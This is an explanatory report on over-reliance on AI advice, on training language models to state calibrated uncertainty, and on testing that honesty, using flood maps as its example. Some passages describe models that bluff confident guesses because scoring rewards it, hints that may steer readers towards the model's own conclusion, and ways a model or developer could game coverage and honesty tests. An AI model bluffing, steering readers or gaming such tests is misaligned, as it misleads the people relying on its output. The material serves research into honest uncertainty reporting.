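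Experts make these errors too. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested pilots choosing an airport for a diversion, with eight pilots in each group. It counted it as over-reliance if a pilot picked Hanover, which the AI recommended, without considering the traffic there. Six of the eight pilots who saw the recommendation did so, compared with one of the eight without AI. The groups were tiny, but the result shows how the two errors can combine, since pilots both followed poor advice and overlooked a problem.

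*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong automated advice made radiologists much less accurate. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

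A *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks suited to their expertise, while several of the nine used online workers who had little reason to care about the answer. Experiments with such workers may therefore overstate the problem. The typical reader of a flood map, such as a home buyer, falls between these two groups, with a strong reason to get the answer right but no training in how to check it.

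### Right advice rejected

Someone who ignored all automated advice would never make an error of commission, but would lose the benefit of good advice. If councillors reject a correct 35% flood estimate for clinic site B and don't raise the floor, they save 50,000 but take on an expected loss of 87,500. The goal is *appropriate reliance*: following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

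*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) shows how to measure over-reliance. In its experiment, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw an AI search engine's answers, four of which were right and four wrong. The table shows what people did when the AI never expressed doubt.

| AI's answer | Participants accepted it | Participants rejected it |
|---|---|---|
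| Right | 88.5% (appropriate reliance) | 11.5% (under-reliance) |
| Wrong | 67.0% (over-reliance) | 33.0% (appropriate reliance) |

A comparison group without AI, who mostly searched the internet, answered 77.9% correctly on the questions the AI got right and 64.7% on those it got wrong. Access to the AI therefore raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 31.7 when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, access would improve their overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 75% of the time (31.7 / (10.6 + 31.7)). Many current systems would exceed that accuracy on questions like these, so discouraging people from using them could do more harm than good.

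Agreement with a wrong answer doesn't prove that the AI caused the mistake, because some people would have got the question wrong anyway. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a stricter measure from the review by Goddard and colleagues. Participants answer before they see the advice, and researchers count how often they switch from a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. Kim and colleagues couldn't use this measure because they had chosen questions that few people could answer unaided.

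Both methods are awkward to use with maps. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a language model's output can be partly correct. The same is true of a flood map, which may be accurate in the town centre but wrong along one bend of the river, so people need to accept part of it and question the rest.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim and colleagues also tested whether expressing doubt helps. Some participants saw a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", at the start of half of the AI's answers. Others saw an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

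People who saw the first-person hedges answered correctly 72.8% of the time, compared with 63.9% for those whose AI never hedged. Those who saw the impersonal hedges were correct 67.9% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement over no hedging. Participants more often took the first-person hedge as a sign of the AI's own limitations, which may be why it had more effect. But the group without any AI did best, at 74.2%.

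Hedges can also lead people to reject correct answers. When the AI was right, the impersonal wording lowered people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%. When the AI was wrong, it raised their accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%. This hedge therefore improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right on less than about 57% of the answers it hedges. The first-person wording lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on correct answers and raised it by 8.4 points on wrong ones, so its limit is about 74%. These limits are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis, but they show why a model shouldn't hedge everything. Hedging answers that are right 80% of the time would make people less accurate with either wording.

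Developers may have a commercial reason to avoid first-person hedges, even though they are more effective than impersonal ones. First-person hedges reduced people's willingness to use the system again from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, while impersonal hedges did not reduce it. Trust ratings hardly changed with either kind, even though first-person hedges changed what people did. This is another reason not to use trust ratings instead of measuring behaviour.

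Small differences in wording can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's". The figure for the neutral "I would answer it's" was 68%, so "pretty sure" lowered reliance while "pretty confident" raised it, and a developer who treated the two as synonyms would mislead users.

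### What people infer from an explanation

A model's internal probabilities often help identify which of its answers are wrong, but its explanations may not convey this information. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely answers from three models, all now old, were to be correct. Participants saw the models' explanations but not their internal probabilities.

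The researchers then compared pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. The models' internal probabilities ranked the right answer higher in about 75 to 78% of pairs. People who had read the standard explanations ranked it higher in only 59 to 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On multiple-choice questions, these people also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting wrong answers. A long methods note could have the same effect on a map's readers, who might take its length as a sign of quality.

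Steyvers and colleagues also tested explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". To simulate a model that expresses its uncertainty accurately, they selected the cases where the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. People's estimates of whether the AI was right became more accurate, but their own answers did not. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one. When people overruled the AI, their answers were right 33% of the time, while the AI answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

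### When a confidence display doesn't help

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), a later experiment using Kim's measures, found no gain in accuracy. Its 192 participants, all with degrees, received eight medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram scoring each step of the reasoning, or red highlighting on words the model had assigned a low probability.

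Participants answered 66% of questions correctly without a display and 62 to 65% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Word highlighting raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The diagram made people check less. They clicked on sources for 32% of questions instead of 56%, and ran web searches for 25% instead of 34%. Some seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking.

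The result may differ from Kim's because Kim's hedges always expressed doubt, whereas Villavicencio and colleagues showed the model's own confidence scores, and such scores are often too high when the answer is wrong. A high score on a wrong answer reassures people when they most need a warning. The two experiments also differed in their participants and in whether they used words or graphics, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

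In an experiment with a map, confidence figures also had no detectable effect on how often people used an AI's suggestions or how much they said they trusted them. Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley (2024), in *Guided By AI*, asked members of the public to find social media posts about an epidemic on a map of an invented city. An AI suggested posts to examine, and some versions showed its confidence as a percentage. The analysis included 392 people.

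However, only 1.5% of the suggestions they accepted were irrelevant in the easy version of the task, and 3% in the hard one. People could check a suggestion in a few seconds by moving the cursor over it and reading the post. The low error rate fits the idea that the effort of checking matters more than the confidence figure.

Access to other sources may also help explain the other results. In Kim's experiment, people could search the web, and they reported doing so for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of those without. Participants in Steyvers's experiment could check answers only against their own knowledge. Hedges may work mainly by prompting people to check other sources, in which case they help only when people have useful sources to check.

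### Other remedies and their costs

Asking people for their own estimate before showing them the AI's reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. This is one of several *cognitive forcing functions*, features that make people stop and think before accepting advice. Another asks people to consider why the AI might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that this also reduced over-reliance, but that people tended to find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. Too much interruption can also reduce performance.

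*Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing functions made automation bias worse, and notes the risk of "alert fatigue", in which doctors stop responding to warnings because there are too many. A home buyer asked to guess a flood probability would have little basis for an answer, and a wild guess could distort how they read the actual estimate. It would be better to ask about something the buyer may know, such as whether the street has flooded before.

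Another option is to show confidence only when it is low. Kim's system worked much like this, hedging some answers and making no comment on the rest. Users might take the absence of a warning as a guarantee, but there was no sign of this with the impersonal hedges. People rejected 32.8% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 33.0% when the AI never hedged. Leaving out phrases such as "I am sure" also avoids the extra reliance they cause. But the system must be able to identify doubtful answers, and an overconfident one will give no warning for many of its mistakes.

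A system could also show two answers, such as estimates from two flood models. When the answers disagreed, readers couldn't simply accept the output. But they would need more time, and many would have no basis for choosing between them. If both models shared a mistake, their agreement would make the mistake more convincing. None of the experiments described here tested this design, so its effect on reliance is uncertain.

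*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it. Explanations therefore help in fewer cases than developers often assume. For example, a buyer told that a house's ground floor is two metres above the 2015 flood mark can go and look, but "low risk because of terrain and drainage" gives them nothing to check.

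Financial incentives reduce over-reliance somewhat. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. In one experiment, this cut requests for AI advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raised accuracy among people with AI access from 11% to 16%, but people without the AI were right 27% of the time. Larger stakes might help more, but the money didn't help participants recognise which answers were wrong.

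*Check the box!* reports that making people responsible for accuracy reduced automation bias in flight simulators, as did telling them about the bias and encouraging them to verify the system. Crews were just as prone to the bias as individuals, so a council shouldn't assume that someone will catch a mistake in a map just because a dozen people have seen it. It could make one member responsible for checking the assumptions and reporting back.

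Feedback on past accuracy had one of the largest effects in these trials, but it is possible only when the actual outcome is known. A flood service could show how its map compared with the last flood in the district, including houses it wrongly showed as safe. This comparison is less useful where no flood has occurred or the model has changed since, and readers may give too much weight to a single flood.

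### Which findings carry over to maps

The effort of checking very probably affects reliance on AI-made maps too, because residents can rarely check a flood map at all. Feedback probably does as well. EJAI's users accepted the map's built-in figures more readily than its chat answers, which is consistent with these findings, though that study was too small to be conclusive. The size of the effects is much less certain, since most of the experiments used questions with one correct answer and planted far more errors than a good system would make.

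The two map experiments also differ from AI-made maps in that the AI added suggestions to an accurate map. Participants could compare the coffee machine it suggested with the distances and queues, or read the post behind a suggested dot. When an AI draws the flood zone, the map itself is the advice, and nothing else on the page would show that a boundary is misplaced.

It is also untested whether a first-person hedge works beside a map. A buyer who reads "I'm not sure, but this house seems to be outside the flood zone" might consult a surveyor, or might look at the map's sharp blue edge and ignore the sentence. These experiments did not test whether a statement about missing data prevents errors of omission, such as never asking about the storm drain.

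A direct test would give residents flood maps, some with a planted error, and measure whether they ask for a survey, question the boundary or buy the house anyway. It should include many accurate maps, so that a design doesn't count as a success if it makes people distrust every map. Participants would also need something to check the maps against, such as a neighbour's account or a photograph of an old flood mark.

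## Training a model to report uncertainty honestly

A caveat helps people only if it appears mainly on estimates that are likely to be wrong. A language model can learn to add caveats this way, but the usual training and testing methods have discouraged it.

### Why guessing pays

Developers train and compare models largely on questions with known answers. On most of these tests, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with a 30% chance of correctly guessing the year a town raised its levee would average 0.3 points by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". Guessing would score higher on average even with a 1% chance of being right. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would score higher only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

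In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams. They imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that admits uncertainty and one that always guesses when unsure. The one that guesses scores higher on tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests of this kind, covering subjects such as science, mathematics and programming.

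Telling a model not to guess may not be enough. Kalai and colleagues asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learnt. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, their theory predicts that a model that has completed only its first stage of training will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The history of one street's drains is a similar kind of fact, and it may not appear in the training text at all. Even then, training can teach the model to report that it lacks this information.

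### What raters reward

Many questions have no answer key, so developers also train models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. The reward model then scores new answers during training. A rater who can't check a flood map's accuracy has to judge it partly by how it looks and how confident the text sounds.

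Early evidence suggested that raters punish doubt more than they reward emphasis. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined human comparisons of answers and found that raters were biased against hedges, while emphatic phrases were slightly more common in rejected answers than in chosen ones. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones even less. Training on such scores favours plain statements, which, like a flood line on a map with no notes, give readers no indication of uncertainty.

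The problem has persisted in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one that then led a standard ranking. The researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Hedging the right answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

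Part of this bias is easy to remove. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers. Fein and colleagues compared the lists for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, found the typical difference and subtracted it. The corrected models still scored direct answers higher on questions where they could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but scored hedged answers higher where they could not. The correction doesn't solve the rater's original problem, because a reward model that can't detect a misplaced flood boundary also can't assess whether a confident caption deserves a high score.

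### Scores that favour honesty

A different scoring rule removes the incentive to bluff. The model gives a *stated confidence*, such as 70%, with each answer. The penalty is the squared difference between that confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. This is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950.

If the true chance of being right is *p* and the stated confidence is *q*, the expected penalty is

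*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*².

Multiplying this out gives (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term doesn't depend on *q*, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so honest reporting gives the lowest average penalty. When the true chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for an overcautious 50%, and 0.30 for stating 100%. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the score that ECMWF uses to train its weather ensemble.

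The interval score that Qin and Andriushchenko used has a simpler form without logarithms. For a 90% interval, the score is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, and lower is better. Suppose the true value is 7. An interval from 2 to 6 is 4 wide and misses by 1, so it scores 4 + 20 = 24. An interval from 1 to 9 contains the true value, so its score is just its width, 8.

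With a penalty factor of 20, a 90% interval gets the best score on average. Raising the upper limit by one centimetre always adds one centimetre to the width, but it cuts the penalty by 20 centimetres if the true value lies well above the limit. Raising the limit therefore improves the score on average as long as the chance of a value above it exceeds 1 in 20. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit, so the best interval leaves a 5% chance on each side.

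### Adding the score to training

Much of today's training is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, kept the usual point for a right answer and subtracted the Brier penalty.

Training needs both the reward for correct answers and the penalty on stated confidence. With the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. With both, a model that honestly reports its chance *p* of being right expects a score of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². That score grows with *p*, so the best strategy is to give the likeliest answer and state its chance honestly.

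Some proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score, would fail here because their penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. An honest model with a 50% chance of being right would expect a reward of 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. It could get 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1 and avoids this problem.

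Damani and colleagues trained a small open model on 20,000 questions that each required two paragraphs of evidence. They mixed the evidence with irrelevant paragraphs and removed one or both of the useful paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model had to detect when evidence was missing. The table gives the *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

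| Training | Accuracy on this type of question | Calibration error on this type | Calibration error on six other sets of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 53 points | 40 points |
| Points for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 46 points |
| The same, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 7 points | 24 points |
| Points for right answers minus the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 3 points | 21 points |

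Training with the combined reward barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions. On unfamiliar questions, the error was still 21 points, although ordinary training had made the base model's calibration worse on those questions. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to two answers that couldn't both be right.

Prompting the conventionally trained model to analyse its own uncertainty helped much less than changing the reward. Its calibration error on familiar questions fell only from 37 to 34 points.

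Other methods use the same principle. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to put more probability on the confidence levels, from 0 to 100%, that have a low Brier penalty. Averaged over five sets of questions, this cut the calibration error from 28 to 11 points for a LLaMA model, but only from 38 to 29 for a Qwen model. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one, where *p* is the stated confidence. This is algebraically identical to the reward that Damani and colleagues used. It reduced the calibration error from 38 to 5 points, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends this type of reward by also using the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

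A model's stated confidence can become more accurate without training. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models play 50 rounds of a quiz with a logarithmic score. An answer given with 90% confidence earned 55 points if right and lost 87 if wrong. At 99%, it earned 60 or lost 187. The researchers then put the record of the game in front of each new question and asked the model to think step by step. The average calibration error across four models fell from 31 to 13 points. Most of the drop came from thinking step by step, which alone lowered the error to 17. The strongest model tested, o3-mini, started at 10 points and improved by little more than one.

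### Confidence that hardly varies

A model can have a serious weakness despite a low calibration error. If it always states its overall accuracy as its confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, like a forecaster who always issues the long-run average. But it doesn't show a resident which streets have less reliable estimates, because the stated confidence is no lower for those streets than for the others.

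Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that calibration rewards may not achieve this. Before such training, three open models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers to a set of mathematics problems. The researchers then trained one of the models with the reward from Damani and colleagues. Its calibration error fell, but it became no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

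This happens because reinforcement learning can strengthen only the outputs that a model tries. If the model almost never states 30%, it gets almost no feedback showing that 30% would have scored better, so it keeps choosing among a few high numbers.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a stage before reinforcement learning that shows the model a full range of confidence values. For each question, they collected 50 answers from the model. They set each answer's target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and that answer's own score, which was 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 were right, a right answer got a target of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. They balanced the examples so that every target appeared equally often. To avoid teaching bad reasoning, they trained the model on both the reasoning and the confidence when an answer was right, but only on the confidence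 when it was wrong.

With this extra stage, the calibration error after reinforcement learning fell from 14 to 9 points on mathematics and from 31 to 18 on general questions. The model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones improved less. On general questions, the chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 69% to 71%, where guessing would give 50%, so a filter that hid every low-confidence answer would still let many mistakes through.

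Calibration in unfamiliar subjects also remains a problem for commercial systems. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) found calibration errors of up to 44% in five commercial models, varying widely by subject and type of conversation. They also warn that a stated percentage, like the single figure per pixel on a flood map, can suggest more precision than its source justifies.

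### Training on what readers conclude

All of these methods score the number that a model states. But a council reads whole paragraphs, and it may misunderstand a well-calibrated phrase. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead scores the forecasts that readers make from the model's text.

One training method started with a question that had a known answer and asked the model to write a paragraph on the topic. A reader then used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer. A paragraph that led the reader to give the correct answer a 60% probability earned ln(0.6) = −0.51, and one that led to 5% earned −3.0. A vague paragraph scored poorly because it didn't help the reader, and a confident falsehood scored worse.

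Before the reader-based stage, the researchers trained the model to express doubt. They sampled many paragraphs on the same topic and had another model merge them into a summary. If 90% of the samples made a claim, the summary stated it with about 90% confidence. They then trained the model on these summaries.

Employing human readers for every training step would have been too expensive, so Band and colleagues used a model to simulate them. They then tested the trained model with human readers. Those who read its output made better calibrated forecasts than people who read output from a model trained only for factual accuracy, and their forecasts were about as accurate or more accurate. In simulated tests, the benefit carried over to science questions and biographies, which the training had not included. However, the researchers trained Llama 2, which is now an old model, and they told readers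 to ignore what they already knew, whereas residents will combine a flood report with their own memories of the street.

Simulated readers can be a poor substitute for real people when the task is harder than reading. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied people judging whether a person or an AI had written a short social media post. An AI gave them hints about which features to look for, but no verdict. The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions, of which only 51.3% were correct. They then trained a small model to predict how people would respond to a hint, and rewarded hints that the model predicted would lead to correct decisions.

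In a randomised experiment with 693 people, those who saw the new hints were right 63.7% of the time, after adjustment for differences between posts and people. The figure was 55.1% when the training had used decisions from a language model simulating humans, and 51.0% when it had used an AI judge's preferences. The simulated humans had been too good at the task, with 76.4% of their decisions correct. A developer who tested a flood map on simulated residents could make the same mistake, because simulated residents might understand terms that confuse real ones.

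The hints gave no explicit verdict, but Shu and colleagues note that the hints' wording could still suggest one. Training might therefore have taught the model to steer people towards its own conclusion without making them better at checking it. Such hints would mislead people whenever the model was wrong.

### From answer keys to maps

Trivia and mathematics questions have one answer that a program can check immediately, whereas a flood map contains thousands of linked estimates, most of which nobody will ever check. A single confidence level for the whole map would mean little. Proper scoring still applies, but trainers need to find places where the truth is known.

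Past floods are one source of outcomes for scoring a model's probabilities. A trainer can give the model only the data that existed before a flood, ask it for probabilities, and score them against surveyed water marks. The flood must be recent enough that no account of it appears in the training text, or the model could reproduce the outcome without forecasting it. Results for houses in the same storm are also not independent. If 10,000 houses stayed dry because the storm turned north, they count as closer to one test than 10,000.

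The Brier score barely penalizes a model for ignoring small risks, such as rare floods. If a house has a 1% chance of flooding this year, stating 0% raises the expected penalty by only 0.01², or 0.0001. A model could tell every such household that it had no flood risk with almost no added penalty, although the chance of a flood over a 30-year mortgage is about 26%. The logarithmic score distinguishes between small probabilities much better. Its tendency to reward deliberately wrong answers matters less here, because the model can't replace "Will this house flood?" with an easier question. The trainer still has to cap the penalty, since one flood at a house given a 0% chance would otherwise make it infinite.

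Held-out observations are more plentiful. A trainer can hide some soil samples, house sales or river gauges, ask the model for a 90% interval at each, and apply the interval score. If the model will have to map districts without measurements, the trainer should hide whole districts as well as scattered points. This training also suits an AI agent that writes code, because the reward can favour agents that run an ensemble or a conformal calculation over those that make up a range. A language model that can run a calibrated tool and report the result faithfully doesn't need to estimate the water depth itself.

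Neither source shows whether the model has noticed a defect in its data. To find out, a trainer can damage a good dataset in a known way, for instance by deleting the storm drains, replacing the 2019 elevation survey with one from 1998 or moving a gauge to the wrong bank. The closest existing example is the experiment in which Damani and colleagues removed paragraphs. Their reward taught the model to lower its confidence when evidence was missing, but not to name what was missing. Naming the missing evidence is often more useful to a council than lowering confidence, because it tells the council whom to ask.

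Planted flaws will always be somewhat artificial. A model might learn to spot a fully deleted layer but still overlook an incomplete layer in a real map. Trainers could reduce this risk by also using defects that specialists have found in published maps, such as the slope calculated from coordinates in degrees.

### Rewarding caveats that matter

Rewarding a model for every caveat would lead it to add too many. A scheme that Guo and colleagues used in a second experiment might avoid this. They trained a model to insert a marker in its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. Using the marker more than twice brought a further penalty.

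With these numbers, using the marker gives a higher average reward when the chance of being right is below about 57%. If that chance is *p*, the average reward is 3.5*p* with the marker and 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) without it. After training, 59% of wrong answers came with a marker, up from 38%. In a related test, where a second check decided which marked answers needed a search for more information, the system caught 88% of its wrong answers, compared with 15% before. About 83% of the answers it flagged were wrong, but the model got more than 70% of the questions in the main test wrong, so marking every answer would also have been right most of the time.

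The same arithmetic can apply to statements about missing data on a map. Suppose a model loses 1 point for a needless caveat and 4 for failing to mention a serious flaw. It then scores better on average by including the caveat when the chance of the flaw is above 20%. A trainer could enforce this using a mix of damaged and sound datasets, giving credit only for naming the actual flaw. A vague caveat such as "Estimates may be inaccurate" would earn nothing on a damaged dataset and lose a point on a sound one.

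A reported flaw may be real but have no effect on the decision, so relevance needs a separate test. Using the engineer's method for sorting assumptions, the trainer can repair the flaw, rerun the flood model and give full credit only if the decision changes. Statements about sources are easier to score because a program can check the survey date in the note against the file the agent loaded.

Evidence from readers supports this emphasis on precision. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people judged an AI partner's contributions to a joint task. When the researchers hedged every incorrect contribution and no correct ones, acceptance of the incorrect ones fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for the correct ones. When the system placed its own hedges, 69% fell on mistakes, and acceptance no longer differed significantly from acceptance without hedges.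 Acceptance of the correct contributions that the system hedged fell from 87% to 49%.

### What developers ask of their models

Two developers have published standards that cover this behaviour. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models treats calibration as part of honesty. Under it, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. The constitution also notes that because Claude works so quickly, it may have to take active steps to keep its work open to human oversight. For a flood map, those steps could include saving the code, the input files and a list of assumptions in a form a specialist can follow.

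The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec asks a model to communicate uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. By that test, a model should mention the blocked culvert beside its estimate, but not a trivial rounding error. The first version, from 2024, also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

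A ranking like this doesn't determine how often a model should hedge. Rewards of 5, 3.5, 0 and −2 follow the same order and make hedging worthwhile when the model has less than a 57% chance of being right. Changing the −2 to −10 keeps the order but raises the threshold to 87%. Whoever trains the model has to choose these numbers, and the right choice depends on how much a missed warning would harm the reader.

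## Testing whether a model reports uncertainty honestly

If a developer promises a council that an AI flood-mapping system reports uncertainty honestly, the council can't check that promise from a few sample maps, because a well-founded caveat and an empty one can look the same. An independent tester could check whether the numbers are right, whether the model has grounds for its wording, whether the output discloses faults in the data, and whether lay readers make better decisions with the output. A system can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, and a developer can game all four.

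Accuracy tests can't replace honesty tests. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model can faithfully report a mistaken judgment, or make a correct claim that conflicts with its own judgment.

### Do the intervals contain the truth?

The tester collects questions with known answers that the model can't have seen, asks for a 90% interval for each, and measures coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. If 62 of 100 intervals contain it, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or about 5 points, so the model's long-run coverage is probably between 52% and 72%, which is clearly below 90%.

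A hundred questions aren't enough to detect a smaller fault, because a model with a true coverage of 90% would score 85% or less about 7% of the time by chance. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to 1 or 2 percentage points, provided that the questions are independent. Questions about 1,000 houses in the same storm are not independent.

The tester should ask the model for intervals at several confidence levels. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, GPT-4o mini's 90% intervals contained the true value 63% of the time, and its 99% intervals did so 64% of the time. Newer models widen their intervals when asked for more confidence, but Qin and Andriushchenko found that they don't widen them enough, and that the shortfall grows as the target rises from 80% to 95%.

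An average can also hide where a model fails. In the same study, coverage was about 86% on questions where the models searched the news once and 65% where they searched five times, probably because the questions with five searches were harder. A test of flood maps should report coverage separately for steep and flat land, and for districts with and without measurements.

A model can achieve good coverage without reporting its uncertainty honestly. It could give infinitely wide intervals for nine questions out of ten and a wrong number for the tenth, and its coverage would be exactly 90%. The interval score used in training prevents this by penalising width. A model might also have memorised the answers. To avoid this, Qin and Andriushchenko tested only models with documented knowledge cutoffs before September 2025, when the first answers became known.

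### Can the numbers tell one site from another?

A model that always gives the long-run average passes a calibration test, even though it doesn't separate lower-risk sites from higher-risk ones. Take a larger version of the clinic example, in which 50 of 200 possible sites flood. One model gives every site the base rate of 25%. Another gives 100 sites a 5% chance of flooding, and 5 of them flood. It gives the other 100 a 45% chance, and 45 of them flood. Both models are perfectly calibrated.

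Raising a floor again costs 50,000 and prevents a loss of 250,000, so it pays when the chance of flooding is above 20%.

| | 25% for every site | 5% for half, 45% for half |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier penalty (lower is better) | 0.1875 | 0.1475 |
| Floors raised | 200 | 100 |
| Floods at sites without a raised floor | 0 | 5 |
| Total cost of floors and flood damage | 10 million | 6.25 million |

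With the first model, the council raises every floor, just as it would if it knew only the district's average. Using the second model saves the council 3.75 million. A tester should therefore compare every model with the base rate. Here the second model's Brier penalty is 21% lower.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) shows that a language model answering factual questions may have to withhold many right answers to avoid wrong ones if its confidence separates the two only weakly. In the paper's simulation, a well-calibrated model is wrong 25% of the time and gives a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one in 71% of pairs. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, the model would have to discard 52% of its right answers. If it ranked 85% of pairs correctly, it would still discard about 28%.

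### Does the wording match the model's grounds?

To check whether a model's wording overstates its confidence, a tester can ask it the same question many times in separate conversations, without needing to know the right answer. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) measures a model's confidence in a claim as the share of its repeated answers that don't contradict the claim. *MetaFaith* (2025) compares this confidence with the claim's *decisiveness*, or how certain its wording sounds, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A response's score is 1 minus the average gap between the two across its claims.

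For example, a model might write that a town has a levee and that the town "almost certainly" raised it in 1998. If all 20 repeated answers mention the levee but only nine give 1998, the model's confidence is 1 for the first claim and 0.45 for the second. If the wording conveys certainty of 1 and 0.95, the gaps between wording and confidence are 0 and 0.5. The average gap is 0.25, so the score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Writing "possibly in 1998" would have scored higher because it sounds less certain.

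Someone has to rate how certain each phrase sounds. Readers interpret words such as "likely" very differently, so if a system serves residents, a sample of residents should do the rating.

The method also works for a whole analysis. If 20 runs of the same agent give water depths from 0.2 to 1.1 metres, but each report gives a margin of only 0.1 metres, the reported margins are too narrow.

An easier check is to ask about alternatives of which exactly one must be true. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models state their confidence in each of four possible answers to a question. The four figures should add up to 100%, but they added up to roughly 198 to 315% when the conversation presented the answer as the model's own, and to 135 to 243% when it came from the user. A tester could ask separately for the chance that a house stays dry, gets up to half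 a metre of water, or gets more, and then check whether the three figures add up to 100%.

Repeated answers can't reveal a mistake that they all share, just as a flood ensemble can't reveal an error common to all its runs. Yona and colleagues call such confident errors "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can correct.

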